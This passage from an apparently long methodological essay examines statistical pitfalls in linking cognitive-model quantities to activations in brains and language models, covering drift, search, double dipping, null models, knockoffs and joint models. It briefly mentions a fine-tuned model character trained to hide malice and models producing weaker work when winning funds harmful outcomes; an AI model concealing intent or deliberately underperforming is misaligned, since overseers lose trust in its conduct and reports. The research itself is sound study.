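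A more thorough solution is to remove the drift from the task. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated an experiment with four clearly marked contexts in random order, each with its own reward probabilities. They regressed activity in the last 200 of 400 trials on these probabilities, which don't drift because the contexts are shuffled. They classified 59% of the real value neurons and only 8.5% of the random walks as value neurons. The regression has to use the true probabilities because the fitted values still change slowly within each context, which brings the problem back. This method lets a researcher study only what the agent has learned by the end, not how its values changed along the way.

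Utilities of separate items have no time order, so drift isn't a concern for Mazeika and colleagues or for Gilg and colleagues unless the order of the questions matters. But items can still depend on one another if they share a topic. If 1,000 tasks fall into 14 topics and utility varies mainly between topics, the data contain closer to 14 independent observations than 1,000. Gilg and colleagues guard against this by testing on unseen topics.

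### The best match among a million features

A search produces chance matches even when nothing drifts. Suppose a researcher compares a fitted series with m features, none of which has any relation to it, over n independent observations. The probability that a given feature's correlation exceeds r in size is roughly (1 − r²)^(n/2). The largest of the m correlations will be near the point where m times this probability equals one, which gives

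r_max ≈ √[1 − m^(−2/n)]

Zhang (2015), in *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection*, proved a bound of this form, with n − 2 in place of n. When m is large, the largest chance correlation is very unlikely to go much above the bound, however strongly the features correlate. If the features are independent and normally distributed, the largest chance correlation comes close to the bound. In a real network it should be somewhat lower, because neighbouring layers carry much of the same information and their features overlap. The proof requires one of the two variables to be normally distributed and, more importantly, the observations to be independent.

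Demircan and colleagues had about 1.3 million candidate features in the two-step game, 16,384 in each of 80 blocks (layers). Only the few dozen per block that varied could match by chance, because a constant feature can't correlate with anything. The researchers used autoencoders partly to reduce the number of comparisons. The table shows the largest correlation expected by chance among all the features and among 40 per block.

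| Features searched | n = 6,000 | n = 600 | n = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 in each of 80 blocks | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 40 in each of 80 blocks | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.49 |

The original game contains 6,000 choices, and if they were all independent, a search could realistically never produce the reported 0.58 by chance. But n may be much smaller, because the choices come from 100 runs of 60 choices each. If every run were identical, the other 99 would add nothing, and n would be 60 at most. Treating dependent measurements as independent is called pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%.

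The runs in the two-step game did differ, however, because each had its own random start and Llama sampled its later actions. With 40 varying features per block, a search should not produce a correlation as large as 0.58 by chance unless the data amount to fewer than about 40 independent observations. That seems unlikely, so search alone probably doesn't explain the result. A real but uninteresting relation with position is harder to exclude, because correcting for the number of features would not remove it.

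### Choosing the model by the match it produces

Demircan and colleagues chose their averaging window of k = 4 transitions partly for how well the averaged errors matched Llama's activations. In their other tasks they used the whole history. If a researcher tries several windows, searches the activations for each series, and keeps a window partly because the match is good, the size of that match is no longer independent evidence for the model, because the researcher used the activations to choose the series.

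Neuroscientists argued fiercely about reused data in 2009. Kriegeskorte, Simmons, Bellgowan and Baker, in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), warned against "double dipping", which means using the same data to select something and then to analyse the selection. The MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, illustrates the danger with a simulation on its website. The researcher selects a brain region because it responds more to condition A than to condition D, and then compares A with B in the same data. The true difference between A and B is zero, but the measured difference is significant at p < 0.01. The false effect disappears when the researcher uses separate data to define the region.

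In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) pointed to studies that reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality scores. Correlations that high are implausible given measurement error. If the two measures had reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, for example, even a perfect relation would produce a measured correlation of only about 0.75. Vul and colleagues surveyed the researchers and concluded that many had picked the points in the brain that correlated best and then reported the correlation at those same points.

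*Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009) disputed this account, arguing that a whole-brain search is a valid single-step test and that the survey had only asked how researchers plotted their results afterwards. Yarkoni (2009) agreed with Vul and colleagues that the correlations were much too large, but blamed small samples combined with strict significance thresholds. With 20 people and a threshold of p < 0.001, a correlation has to reach 0.68 to be reported, so every published value will be at least that high even if the true correlation is 0.3.

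Both sides were partly right, since a search can validly test whether any relation exists and still exaggerate its strength. The exaggeration is smaller when there is more independent data. With 6,000 independent observations, a correlation needs to reach only 0.04 to pass a threshold of p < 0.001, so the threshold inflates a correlation of 0.58 very little. With 60 observations, it needs to reach 0.41, and the problem starts to resemble the one in brain imaging.

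Choosing k probably raised the correlation only slightly. Trying ten windows is at worst like searching ten times as many features. With 40 features per block, that raises the largest chance correlation from 0.05 to 0.06 for n = 6,000 and from 0.49 to 0.54 for n = 60. The real increase would be smaller, because windows of similar length produce similar series.

Averaging the errors also makes the series change more slowly. Two neighbouring averages of four errors share three of them, so they correlate at 0.75 even if the errors themselves are unrelated from one step to the next. Longer windows slow the series further, and slow series are more likely to match a drifting activation by chance. "Prediction error" usually means the latest error, so a feature that follows the average of the last four represents something different.

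The simplest precaution is to choose k, the block and the feature using 50 runs, then report the correlation in the other 50. This removes the selection bias with little extra work. It doesn't correct for drift, because a feature that only tracks the episode number will do so in both halves of the data.

Selection can also make comparisons over time misleading. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of researchers who group neurons by their activity before a treatment. Afterwards, the least active neurons seem to have become more active, and the most active ones less active. This happens because some neurons were in each group only by chance, and their later activity tends to be closer to average. Similarly, someone who picks the features that best match value at one checkpoint of a network should expect a weaker match at the next, even if training has changed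 nothing.

### Repeating the search on randomised networks

A null model can cover several of these problems at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made no correction for the number of comparisons. Interpretability methods can do something similar with a network whose weights are random. The paper separates four kinds of failure:

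- **Estimation error:** results vary with the data, random seeds and settings, or nobody has corrected for the number of comparisons.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation that the method allows fits the network poorly.
- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **Mismatch with the claim:** the researcher measures one thing and claims another, for example by presenting the fact that a probe can read a concept as evidence that the network computes it.

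Chance matches from slow drift or a wide search are mainly estimation errors, and better statistics can deal with them. According to the paper, non-identifiability is the more fundamental problem.

Its proposed test compares the trained network with B randomised ones. The researcher applies the whole method to each network and records a score T, such as the accuracy of a probe. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomised networks with T at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

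With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. With 100 it is 0.0099.

Probes that predicted the sentiment of film reviews from BERT, an older language model, beat random guessing at every layer, but at no layer were they significantly better than probes on the same layer of 100 randomised copies. Probes for parts of speech were significantly better only at the middle layers. Another probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model. It explained about 45% of the variance using only the embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for tokens before the first layer. With randomised layers on top of the embeddings, it still explained about 38% at the last layer. It did better with the trained layers, but they added far less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

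To use this test in a two-stage analysis, a researcher could give the randomised networks transcripts of games that the trained network played. The choices, rewards and fitted series then stay the same, and only the activations change. The text includes reward amounts and episode numbers, so some of that information will pass through the random layers, and some features will correlate with the prediction error. Repeating the search of Demircan and colleagues in this way would show how much of the 0.58 comes from the text alone. The researcher has to repeat the whole search, including training the autoencoders and choosing k, because a best match is comparable only with other best matches. For 80 blocks and 20 randomised networks, that means training 1,600 autoencoders.

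Demircan and colleagues used a simpler control in their grid world, where Llama predicted the moves of a Q-learning program. They computed a second set of values from the same sequence of moves with random rewards, and the features correlated more strongly with the values from the true rewards. This counts against position alone as the explanation, since both sets of values come from the same positions in the text.

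Researchers can also randomise only some layers, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained network. Each null model removes something different. For example, a random rotation of the activations preserves everything a linear probe can read, so it can test only whether individual units are special. Shuffling the fitted series trial by trial destroys its drift, so the shuffled series can't serve as a control for drift.

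*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls a comparison with randomised networks a low bar. A trained network may well track position more closely than a random one, so a feature that only tracks position could pass. A layer can also fail the test even though it contains the information, for example if the information was already in the embeddings.

### Controlling the share of false discoveries

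Sometimes the aim is to find all the features that relate to a quantity, not only the best one. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a statistical method called knockoffs for this. The method gives every feature an artificial copy. The copies correlate with one another and with the other features as the originals do, but they contain no information about the target beyond what the originals already provide. A regression then receives the originals and the copies together, and each feature's score is

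W = |weight of the original| − |weight of its copy|

For a feature with nothing to add, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are false. The researcher accepts features with W of at least τ, where τ is the smallest threshold that satisfies

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −τ) / (number of features with W ≥ τ) ≤ q

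Under the method's assumptions, the expected share of false discoveries is then at most q.

Enkhbayar took 4,096 sentences from film reviews and the 512 most active of 32,768 autoencoder features in one layer of Pythia-70M. With q = 0.1, the method selected 129 features as related to sentiment, using a score threshold of 0.158. At most 11 features can therefore have scored below −0.158, and this imbalance is the evidence that many of the 129 carry a signal.

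The paper also reports that the selected features score 5.4 times as high as the rest, with an effect size d of 1.79. These figures are circular because the features were selected using the same scores. If the scores were pure noise from a normal distribution, the top quarter would still score about twice as high as the rest, with a d of about 2.7.

Enkhbayar also concludes that about 75% of the features carry no relevant signal, which doesn't follow. The method tests whether a feature adds anything to the others, so it may reject two useful features because they carry the same information. Limiting false discoveries doesn't limit how many real ones the method misses. That limit also depends on the copies being accurate, but they came from a normal distribution, whereas autoencoder features are zero most of the time. Preselecting active features may also have excluded rare but relevant ones,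 as the paper acknowledges.

The procedure has another problem with fitted values and prediction errors. It adds fresh random noise to the copies on every observation. This is reasonable for unrelated sentences, but in a series of trials it would make the copies drift less than the originals. A drifting feature could then score higher than its copy, and count as a discovery, without having any relation to value.

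## Does a match show that the network computes this quantity and not a related one?

A language model's activations depend on the text it has read. So do the values and prediction errors that a researcher computes, because the choices and rewards are in that text. Two functions of the same text will usually correlate to some extent, so a match can pass every test for chance even if the network never computes the researcher's quantity.

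Learned value shows how easily this happens. If an agent picks the same option every time, the update rule for V unrolls into a weighted sum of past rewards:

V(t) = α[r(t−1) + (1−α)·r(t−2) + (1−α)²·r(t−3) + …]

When rewards are independent, the last k of them account for 1 − (1−α)^(2k) of the variance of V. With α = 0.5, three rewards account for 98%, and with α = 0.1, ten account for 88%. If a network's activations held recent rewards separately and the network never added them up, a linear probe would still recover V almost perfectly, because the probe's weights add them up. Searching single features avoids this problem, but a single feature can still correlate with V while representing a related quantity. For example, a feature that holds only the last reward correlates with V at √[α(2−α)], which is 0.87 for α = 0.5 and 0.44 for α = 0.1.

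### A policy that passes for values

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein built an agent for which any value signal had to be a mistake. It learns a policy directly and has no values. A single number W sets the probability of choosing A,

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−W))

and after each choice W changes by α(2r − 1)(a − P(A)), where a is 1 if the agent chose A and 0 if it chose B. A rewarded choice becomes more likely and an unrewarded one less likely. With α = 0.17, an agent that starts at W = 0 and receives a reward for choosing A moves to W = 0.085, and P(A) rises from 0.50 to 0.52. This was enough to learn the task. The agent got through the four blocks in 228 trials on average.

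They then fitted a Q-learning model to its choices anyway, computed the two action values, and regressed the simulated neurons' firing rates on them. Every neuron's firing rate followed P(A), but the standard test classified 38% of the neurons as value neurons, compared with the 9.5% expected by chance.

In the fitted model, the probability of choosing A depends on V_A − V_B, so a policy neuron correlates positively with one value and negatively with the other. The test correctly treats the neuron as a policy neuron if both slopes are significant, but this happened for only 14% of policy neurons. Spike counts are noisy, and each slope was significant in only about a third of the neurons. Often only one slope was significant, and the test then labels the neuron as coding that value alone, even though the other slope is not zero and the data were just too noisy to detect it. For example, a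 neuron with t statistics of 2.1 and −1.8 is labelled a "value of A" neuron, although its two slopes are almost equal and opposite.

Researchers often add the choice itself to the regression to guard against this. Doing so hardly helped, and 36% of the policy neurons still passed. A choice is a single random draw from the policy, so it carries little information about whether P(A) was 0.6 or 0.9. Discarding every neuron that correlated significantly with choice left 24%.

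Language models have the same problem in a different form. At the token just before an action, the network's output is its policy, so some activations there must encode it. Demircan and colleagues recorded Llama at this point and found features that correlate with Q-values. With thousands of trials, a regression on both values would probably detect both slopes, but a search that keeps the feature best correlated with one value never estimates the slope for the other. Unlike with a rat, though, researchers can read P(A) directly from a language model's output and use it as a rival regressor.

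Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's own remedy uses the sum and the difference of the two values. Their covariance is

cov(V_A + V_B, V_A − V_B) = var(V_A) − var(V_B)

which is zero if both values vary equally. A policy neuron should then follow only the difference. A neuron that tracks how good the situation is overall should follow only the sum, and a neuron for the value of one option should follow both. They tried this in the design with shuffled contexts, regressing on the true reward probabilities. Of the real value neurons, 32% passed both tests, compared with 5% of the policy neurons and 0.2% of the random walks. A study therefore needs clearly more than 5% of its neurons to pass before the result favours values over policy.

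The method works only once learning has stabilised. Researchers still have to decide what counts as a value signal, because a neuron could follow any mixture aV_A + bV_B. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein suggest that the distribution of slopes across all neurons may be more useful than a label for each one.

### Testing the parts of a prediction error

The obvious alternative to a prediction error, δ = r − V, is the reward r alone. When rewards are independent, a feature that copies the reward correlates with δ at √[(2−α)/2], where α is the learning rate. This correlation is 0.97 for α = 0.1 and never falls below 1/√2. A high correlation with δ is therefore very weak evidence that the feature depends on the expected value V.

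The formula suggests a better test, which is to enter the two parts separately:

s = b_r·r + b_V·V + noise

A prediction error requires a positive slope for reward (b_r > 0) and a negative slope for value (b_V < 0). Ideally the two slopes are also the same size, but a wrong learning rate can change the size of b_V, so testing its sign is safer. Detecting b_V also takes more data. If reward and value are uncorrelated, reaching the same t statistic takes (2−α)/α times as many trials for b_V as for b_r, which is 19 times as many at a learning rate of α = 0.1.

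Another possibility is that a feature might respond to surprise, the size of the error |δ| regardless of its sign. If rewards are 0 or 1, |δ| is 1 − V after a reward and V after no reward, so its slope for value changes sign between the two cases, while the slope of δ does not. Estimating the slope separately in each case therefore distinguishes surprise from signed error.

| What the feature follows | Slope for reward | Slope for value, rewarded trials | Slope for value, unrewarded trials |
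|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | Positive | 0 | 0 |
| Value only | 0 | Positive | Positive |
| Prediction error | Positive | Negative | Negative |
| Surprise | Positive if V is below 0.5, negative if above | Negative | Positive |

In their October 2024 preprint, Demircan and colleagues correlate features with the whole error and don't test its parts. The two-step game would allow an unusually clean test. The first choice earns no points, so a feature that only follows points has nothing to follow there. A feature for the temporal difference error should still rise with the value of the state reached and fall with the value of the action taken. At the second choice, the parts are the points and Q. (The activations come from just before an action, so the parts have to come from transitions already in the text.)

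Because the payoffs are fixed, the value Q moves towards the reward r as learning goes on, and late in a run the regression can hardly separate them. The most useful data would be the runs in which the rewards or transitions changed partway through, because the old value and the new reward then differ.

A more recent claim needs the same test. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports "dopamine neurons" that encode prediction errors while a language model works through a problem. The researchers split each answer into paragraphs and estimated the expected reward at each boundary by having the model finish the answer several times from that point. The prediction error is essentially the change in this estimate from one boundary to the next. They trained a probe to predict the error from activations, using only paragraphs where the error's magnitude exceeded 0.3.

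The signal might track the current value rather than the change in value. If the values at two neighbouring boundaries were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the later value alone would correlate with the change at 0.71, and dropping every change smaller than 0.3 would raise this to 0.89. Real neighbouring values are related, so the true figures will differ. But the filter tends to keep paragraphs in which a large rise ends at a high value or a large fall ends at a low one, which makes the two quantities harder to tell apart. A regression with the earlier and later values as separate terms would show whether the signal falls as the earlier value rises.

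### Two maps and two error signals

Another approach is to compute several candidate quantities and see which matches best. Demircan and colleagues did this in a task without rewards. Llama read a sequence of 401 words, generated by a random walk on a graph, and predicted each next word. The graph had 15 nodes in three communities of five, with a few "bottleneck" nodes linking them. Every node had four neighbours, so the best possible accuracy was 25%, and Llama averaged 24.3%. The researchers repeated this 20 times with new random words as node names.

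They compared two maps of the graph. The transition matrix T(s, s′) holds the probability that s′ comes directly after s. The successor representation M(s, s′) holds the expected number of visits to s′ from s onwards, including the present one, with later visits discounted by γ. A learner can acquire M from a temporal difference error with one entry per word,

δ = 1(s_t) + γM(s_(t+1), ·) − M(s_t, ·)

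where 1(s_t) is a list with a 1 for the current word and zeros elsewhere. For each column of each map, the researchers found the feature that correlated best, and then averaged. The successor representation reached 0.62 and the transition matrix 0.49. For the error signals the gap was far larger. The temporal difference error reached 0.60, while a surprise signal, based on the negative log probability of the next word under T, reached 0.18. Demircan and colleagues conclude that Llama learns the graph through temporal difference learning.

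The two maps aren't equally easy to match, however. M counts the present visit, so its column for a word is highest when that word is the current one. T has a zero there because the walk never stays in place. Predicting the next word requires the current one, so we should expect Llama to have features that stand for single words. On a graph with this layout, with γ = 0.99 and both maps fully learned, a feature that is active only when the current word is s correlates at about 0.58 with the column for s in M. The highest correlation between a feature of this kind and a column of T is 0.44, which occurs when the feature stands for a neighbour of that column's word. These values are close to the reported 0.62 and 0.49, and the gap is almost the same. The comparison is rough because the maps in the study were still being learned during each run, but features for single words might explain most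 of the reported gap.

Once learned, the maps also contain the same information, since M = (I − γT)^(−1), where I is the identity matrix. One other result does suggest that Llama learned more than word identity. From about layer 20 onwards, a linear classifier trained on 19 runs could identify the bottleneck nodes in the remaining run, even though the names were random. But a learner could work out the bottlenecks from either map.

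For the error signals, smoothness is the bigger concern, because smooth series match drifting activations more easily by chance. For 401 steps and a layer with 40 varying features, the best chance correlation is about 0.14 if the steps are independent. It rises to about 0.40 if the series and the features each have a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring steps, and to about 0.55 if that correlation is 0.95. In this task Demircan and colleagues averaged the temporal difference error over the whole history, while their formula for surprise has no averaging. Surprise also varies sharply, from 1.4 for a transition with a probability of 1/4 to 4.6 for one with a probability of 1/100, and a few large values can dominate a correlation.

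So smoothness alone could account for much of the difference between 0.18 and 0.60 if the features drift slowly enough, but whether they do is unknown. The researchers repeated the comparison with a measure of similarity between whole sets of activations, and the same quantities scored higher, but the quantities still differed in smoothness and M still included the current word. Averaging both error signals over the same window would be an easy test. Swapping runs would also be a fair test here, unlike in the two-step game, because each run has its own random walk.

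### Uncertainty or a count of uses

The uncertainty that Pan and colleagues looked for in the alchemy game is, on any given trial, a transformed count of uses, so a match could mean that the network computes the count instead.

Suppose equal numbers of elements have been used 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 9 times. Their uncertainty then correlates at −0.89 with the number of uses and at 0.82 with a binary variable that is 1 for elements never used and 0 for the rest. The best feature in Llama reached a correlation of 0.73 with uncertainty. A feature that registers only whether the element's name appeared in an earlier trial could produce a correlation that high.

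This feature's position in layer 2 also fits the simpler reading. The prompt contains the history of trials, and a language model's attention can compare a word with its earlier occurrences. That is enough to produce a rough count without estimating what the player still has to learn. When Pan and colleagues switched the feature off, most of Llama's moves became invalid, which would be odd if the feature only guided exploration.

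Changing the prompt could distinguish the two readings. A researcher could mention some elements repeatedly outside the record of trials, for example in an extra list, which would raise the number of mentions without changing the number of uses. Or the researcher could hold the number of uses constant and vary how many of the element's possible partners remain untried, which should affect uncertainty in the ordinary sense. The formula ignores the partners, so even a perfect match with it wouldn't show that Llama represents uncertainty in that sense.

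### Preference or description

An item's text is a good predictor of a language model's preference for it. If the model usually picks mathematics problems and avoids harmful requests, a probe that detects mathematics and harm will predict the model's utilities well.

Gilg and colleagues use a text-encoder baseline to test how well a description of a text's content alone predicts the utilities. A text encoder turns a text into a list of numbers describing its content and makes no choices of its own. The language-model probes beat this baseline by more on unseen topics than on familiar ones. In an earlier write-up of the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a smaller encoder's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.35 on unseen topics, compared with 0.82 for the probe on Gemma.

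Another comparison in the write-up weakens the evidence from that gap. A probe on the pre-trained version of Gemma, before it was trained to act as an assistant, reached 0.63. This version hardly has the assistant's preferences, yet its activations predict them much better than the small encoder does. A large network contains more information about a text than a small one does. The write-up raises the possibility that pre-training produces complex descriptive features that correlate with value, as the description "this action leads to food" correlates with wanting.

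A better test holds the task fixed and changes the preference. Gilg and colleagues took 500 harmful requests, paired each with a harmless version on the same topic, and wrote a response that fulfilled each request. They then read the probe at the end of the response. Under the default assistant, Gemma's probe scored the harmful items 4.52 lower than the harmless ones. Under an evil persona, it scored them 1.15 higher. A text-encoder probe on the same conversations gave differences of −3.23 and −1.01, so the gap narrowed but didn't reverse.

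The reversal is good evidence against a fixed description of the task, but it is rather fragile. It appeared only in Gemma, and only when the researchers read the probe after the response. At the end of the user's message, and at every position in Qwen, the evil persona narrowed the difference without reversing it. The encoder's scores for true and false statements also reversed when a prompt told the model to lie, although this doesn't mean that the encoder prefers falsehoods.

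Transfer to the evil persona also seems to depend on details of the method. The earlier write-up tested a persona with the same name and a very similar prompt. The assistant's probe scored −0.16 at predicting that persona's utilities, about what copying the assistant's preferences would give. The later paper used a different set of tasks, read the activations at a different token, and found 0.24.

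Smaller changes gave steadier results. In one experiment, the prompt contained a ten-sentence biography, and the researchers changed only the sentence about one interest, such as from fascination with talks on AI to boredom with them. Of the probe's scores for 50 tasks, the score for the task on that interest changed the most in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen. Both versions of the sentence name the subject, so a feature for overlap between prompt and task can't explain this.

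### Does the probe track compliance with the prompt?

A feature for "the prompt approves of this" could explain it, though. On this reading, the probe tracks how well a task fits the instructions, and the network needs no preference beyond following them. Gilg and colleagues take the objection seriously and give several replies:

- They trained the probe without any persona prompt, so nothing in its training rewarded a feature for compliance with one.
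- They used prompts that pull in two directions, such as love of cheese and boredom with mathematics, and tested tasks like a mathematics problem about cheese. The change in the probe's score still correlated with the change in choices at 0.86 to 0.88. The prompt doesn't determine how the model weighs the two.
- They repeated the analysis on versions of Llama 3.1 8B whose characters came from fine-tuning, with no persona prompt at all. A probe from the ordinary version predicted each character's utilities better than the ordinary version's own utilities did. For a character trained to hide malice, those utilities correlated at −0.14 with the character's, and the probe reached 0.25.
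- Steering along the probe's direction could make a persona choose tasks that its prompt told it to dislike.

The fine-tuned characters are the most convincing reply, because there is no prompt to comply with. But a correlation of 0.25 is weak, and the probe didn't transfer to the sadistic version of Qwen at all. The first reply is also weaker than it sounds, because the default assistant has been trained extensively on which requests to accept or refuse, so its preferences may largely reflect what its role calls for. A feature that represents whether something is appropriate for the current role would predict the assistant's choices, change with the persona and survive fine-tuning. If all of a system's preferences belong to some role, it's hard to say how such a feature would differ from a preference. Gilg and colleagues accept that they haven't ruled out every explanation based on instructions.

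### When utilities predict choices but not effort

If fitted utilities reflect what motivates the network, they should also predict its behaviour outside the questions used to measure them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, June 2026) tested this by offering language models rewards for good work, using outcomes the models had ranked highly.

They used Mazeika and colleagues' Thurstonian method to fit utilities for seven language models in four domains: saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals, and political policies.

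The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and domain. In three of the domains, the outcomes differ in how many lives they save, and within each religion, country or species the utilities followed that number almost perfectly. A rule of "more is better" would therefore get many of the choices right, which explains part of this accuracy. For the policies, which involve no such numbers, the average was 92.1%.

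Each model then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. Zhou and Ackerman wrote the prompts in pairs that differed only in this outcome. One prompt used an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking, and the other used one from the bottom third. Three other language models judged each pair of texts without seeing the outcomes.

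| Comparison | Share of wins for the first-named prompt | Clear effect in the expected direction (of 28 model–task combinations) |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility against low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
| Added plea for effort against none | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 |

The 95% interval for the first row runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so a small effect is possible but a large one isn't. The percentages leave out ties, which made up more than half of the 8,400 pairs. Larger differences in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. The plea for effort easily beat the ordinary prompts, and the high-utility prompts did no better than the ordinary ones, so the models weren't already doing their best.

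The results for the plea for effort show that the judges could detect a difference, though they may have been responding partly to length. The plea added about 17 words to an essay and 66 to an incident report, and the judges tended to favour longer texts. The high-utility outcomes added fewer than two words to either.

However, when winning would fund something harmful, the models' texts won only 40.5% of the time against texts written with no outcome at stake, so consequences can affect the quality of the work. Zhou and Ackerman chose the harmful outcomes because models had probably been trained against them, so the drop may be a mild form of refusal. It may also mean that outcomes matter only when they are much worse than anything in the fitted rankings. And a model trained to write well for every user may have little room to improve in response to an incentive, whatever it prefers.

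The study didn't examine activations. It bears more directly on the work of Mazeika and colleagues, who asked about hypothetical outcomes, than on that of Gilg and colleagues, whose models went on to do the tasks they chose. But it does limit what "utility" can mean in a claim about a probe. If a probe predicts fitted utilities, the activations contain information that predicts answers to preference questions, but those answers may be weak evidence of what the network will work for. Researchers could run such a probe on the outcomes in Zhou and Ackerman's prompts. If its score differed between the high-utility and low-utility outcomes while the writing stayed the same, the network would be representing the ranking without using it as an incentive.

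## Does fitting behaviour and activations together remove the errors?

A joint model estimates the behavioural parameters, the neural parameters and the link between them at the same time, so it never treats an estimate as an observation. If the model is right, this removes attenuation and gives accurate standard errors. However, it can't fix a wrong cognitive model, and with thousands of activations to draw on, it can make the error hard to detect.

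Most work on joint fitting comes from neuroscience. In *A Bayesian framework for simultaneously modeling neural and behavioral data*, Turner, Forstmann and colleagues (2013) objected that a two-stage analysis uses the brain data only to support or refute the cognitive model, not to help estimate its parameters.

### One distribution for both sets of parameters

For agent j, let θ_j stand for the parameters of the cognitive model, such as a learning rate. Let δ_j stand for the parameters of a neural model, such as the slope of an activation on prediction error. The covariance form of the joint model then has three lines, in which "~" means "follows the distribution":

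choices_j ~ Behav(θ_j)

activations_j ~ Neural(δ_j)

(θ_j, δ_j) ~ Normal(μ, Σ)

The third line makes the link. It describes how the parameters vary together from agent to agent, with means μ and a covariance matrix Σ. With one parameter on each side, the matrix is

Σ = [ τ_θ², ρτ_θτ_δ ; ρτ_θτ_δ, τ_δ² ]

where the semicolon separates the two rows, τ_θ and τ_δ are standard deviations between agents, and ρ is the correlation of interest. With several parameters on each side, the off-diagonal entry becomes a block of correlations between behaviour and activations. The posterior distribution of everything unknown is proportional to

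p(μ, Σ) × Π_j Behav(choices_j | θ_j) · Neural(activations_j | δ_j) · Normal(θ_j, δ_j | μ, Σ)

Software explores this posterior by drawing thousands of samples, each with a value for every parameter, including ρ.

Suppose two parameters correlate at 0.8 across agents, and the estimates of each have a reliability of 0.5. A two-stage analysis then gives a correlation of 0.4. The joint model estimates the uncertainty in each agent's parameters from that agent's trials, so it attributes half of the variance in the estimates to error and recovers the correlation of 0.8.

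This correction adds no information. With 20 agents, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.4 runs from about −0.05 to 0.72. Correcting for a reliability of 0.5 doubles both ends, so the true correlation could be anything from −0.1 to 1, the maximum possible.

Turner and colleagues also use the model to predict an agent's neural parameters when only its choices were recorded. The prediction combines the agent's behaviour with the relationship between behaviour and neural parameters in the other agents. In principle this would work for a language model whose developer keeps its activations private, but only if a neural parameter meant the same thing in every network.

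### The 2026 toolbox

Stevenson, Miletić and Forstmann (2026) released software that fits covariance models to brain scans, described in *Building bridges between brain and behavior*. They demonstrated it on an existing experiment in which people judged the direction of moving dots and rated their confidence. Their cognitive model includes a drift rate, the speed at which evidence for a decision builds up. They asked whether people whose drift rate depends more on confidence also have brain responses that depend more on confidence.

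The highest correlation was 0.87, in the right nucleus accumbens, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.97. When Stevenson and colleagues fitted behaviour and scans separately and correlated the estimates, the correlations were lower, and the one for this region was no longer distinguishable from zero. They attribute the difference to attenuation.

That is plausible, but nobody knows the true correlations in a real experiment, so the comparison can't show which estimates are closer to them. The result for the nucleus accumbens could also be due to chance. Of the 20 correlations reported, for confidence and for difficulty in ten regions, it is the only one whose interval excludes zero, and we should expect about one such interval by chance. The argument that joint estimates are unbiased also assumes a correct model, but the fitted model overestimated response times, error rates and the response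 of one brain region.

The number of correlations also limits the covariance form. A model with p parameters per agent has p(p − 1)/2 correlations, or 2,926 for the 77 parameters in this example. Stevenson and colleagues therefore estimated only selected blocks, and the fit took 50 minutes on a laptop. One learning rate and the 8,192 activations in a layer of Llama 3 70B would have about 33.6 million correlations, and each agent would supply only one data point for estimating them. The covariance form therefore suits studies that compare a few parameters across many networks or checkpoints. Evans, Galdo and colleagues add in *Joint Modeling* that such models often lose the time course of the cognitive process.

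Multiplying Behav and Neural in the posterior assumes that, once the parameters are fixed, chance variation in the choices is unrelated to chance variation in the activations. This assumption can fail when both come from the same runs, because an odd prompt can disturb both. Suppose the true correlation is zero, the reliabilities are both 0.5 and the two errors correlate at 0.3. A two-stage analysis would give a false correlation of 0.15. The joint model removes the error from the variances but not from the covariance, so its estimate is 0.3. Recording choices and activations in separate runs would avoid this problem.

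### Putting the activations into the choice rule

The directed form works trial by trial. A neural signal s(t) sets a parameter of the cognitive model:

θ(t) = γ₀ + γ₁s(t)

choice(t) ~ Behav(θ(t))

For the agent with two options, the signal might set how strongly choice depends on value:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[γ₀ + γ₁s(t)]·[V_A(t) − V_B(t)]))

The researcher estimates γ₀, γ₁ and the learning rate together from the choices. If γ₁ is zero, the signal adds nothing to what the cognitive model already predicts.

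This form requires the researcher to assume a direction of influence. *A Joint Modelling Approach to Analyze Risky Decisions* used the covariance form instead, to avoid assuming that the neural measure drives the cognitive one or the reverse. The direction is less controversial in a network because activations produce the choices, although a particular activation may play no part in them.

*Prior probability biases perceptual choices by modulating the accumulation rate* uses the directed form. The researchers used two components of the electrical activity at people's scalps, one early and one late, to set the drift rate on each trial. They compared models by the deviance information criterion, a measure of fit with a penalty for complexity, where lower scores are better. The model with both components scored −3,252, against −2,273 with only the early one and −2,661 with only the late one,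 so adding either component to the other improved the score.

They also report that the two components explain 91% of the variance in the estimated drift rates. This is weaker evidence because those drift rates seem to have come from the model that already contained the components, in which case much of the agreement is built in.

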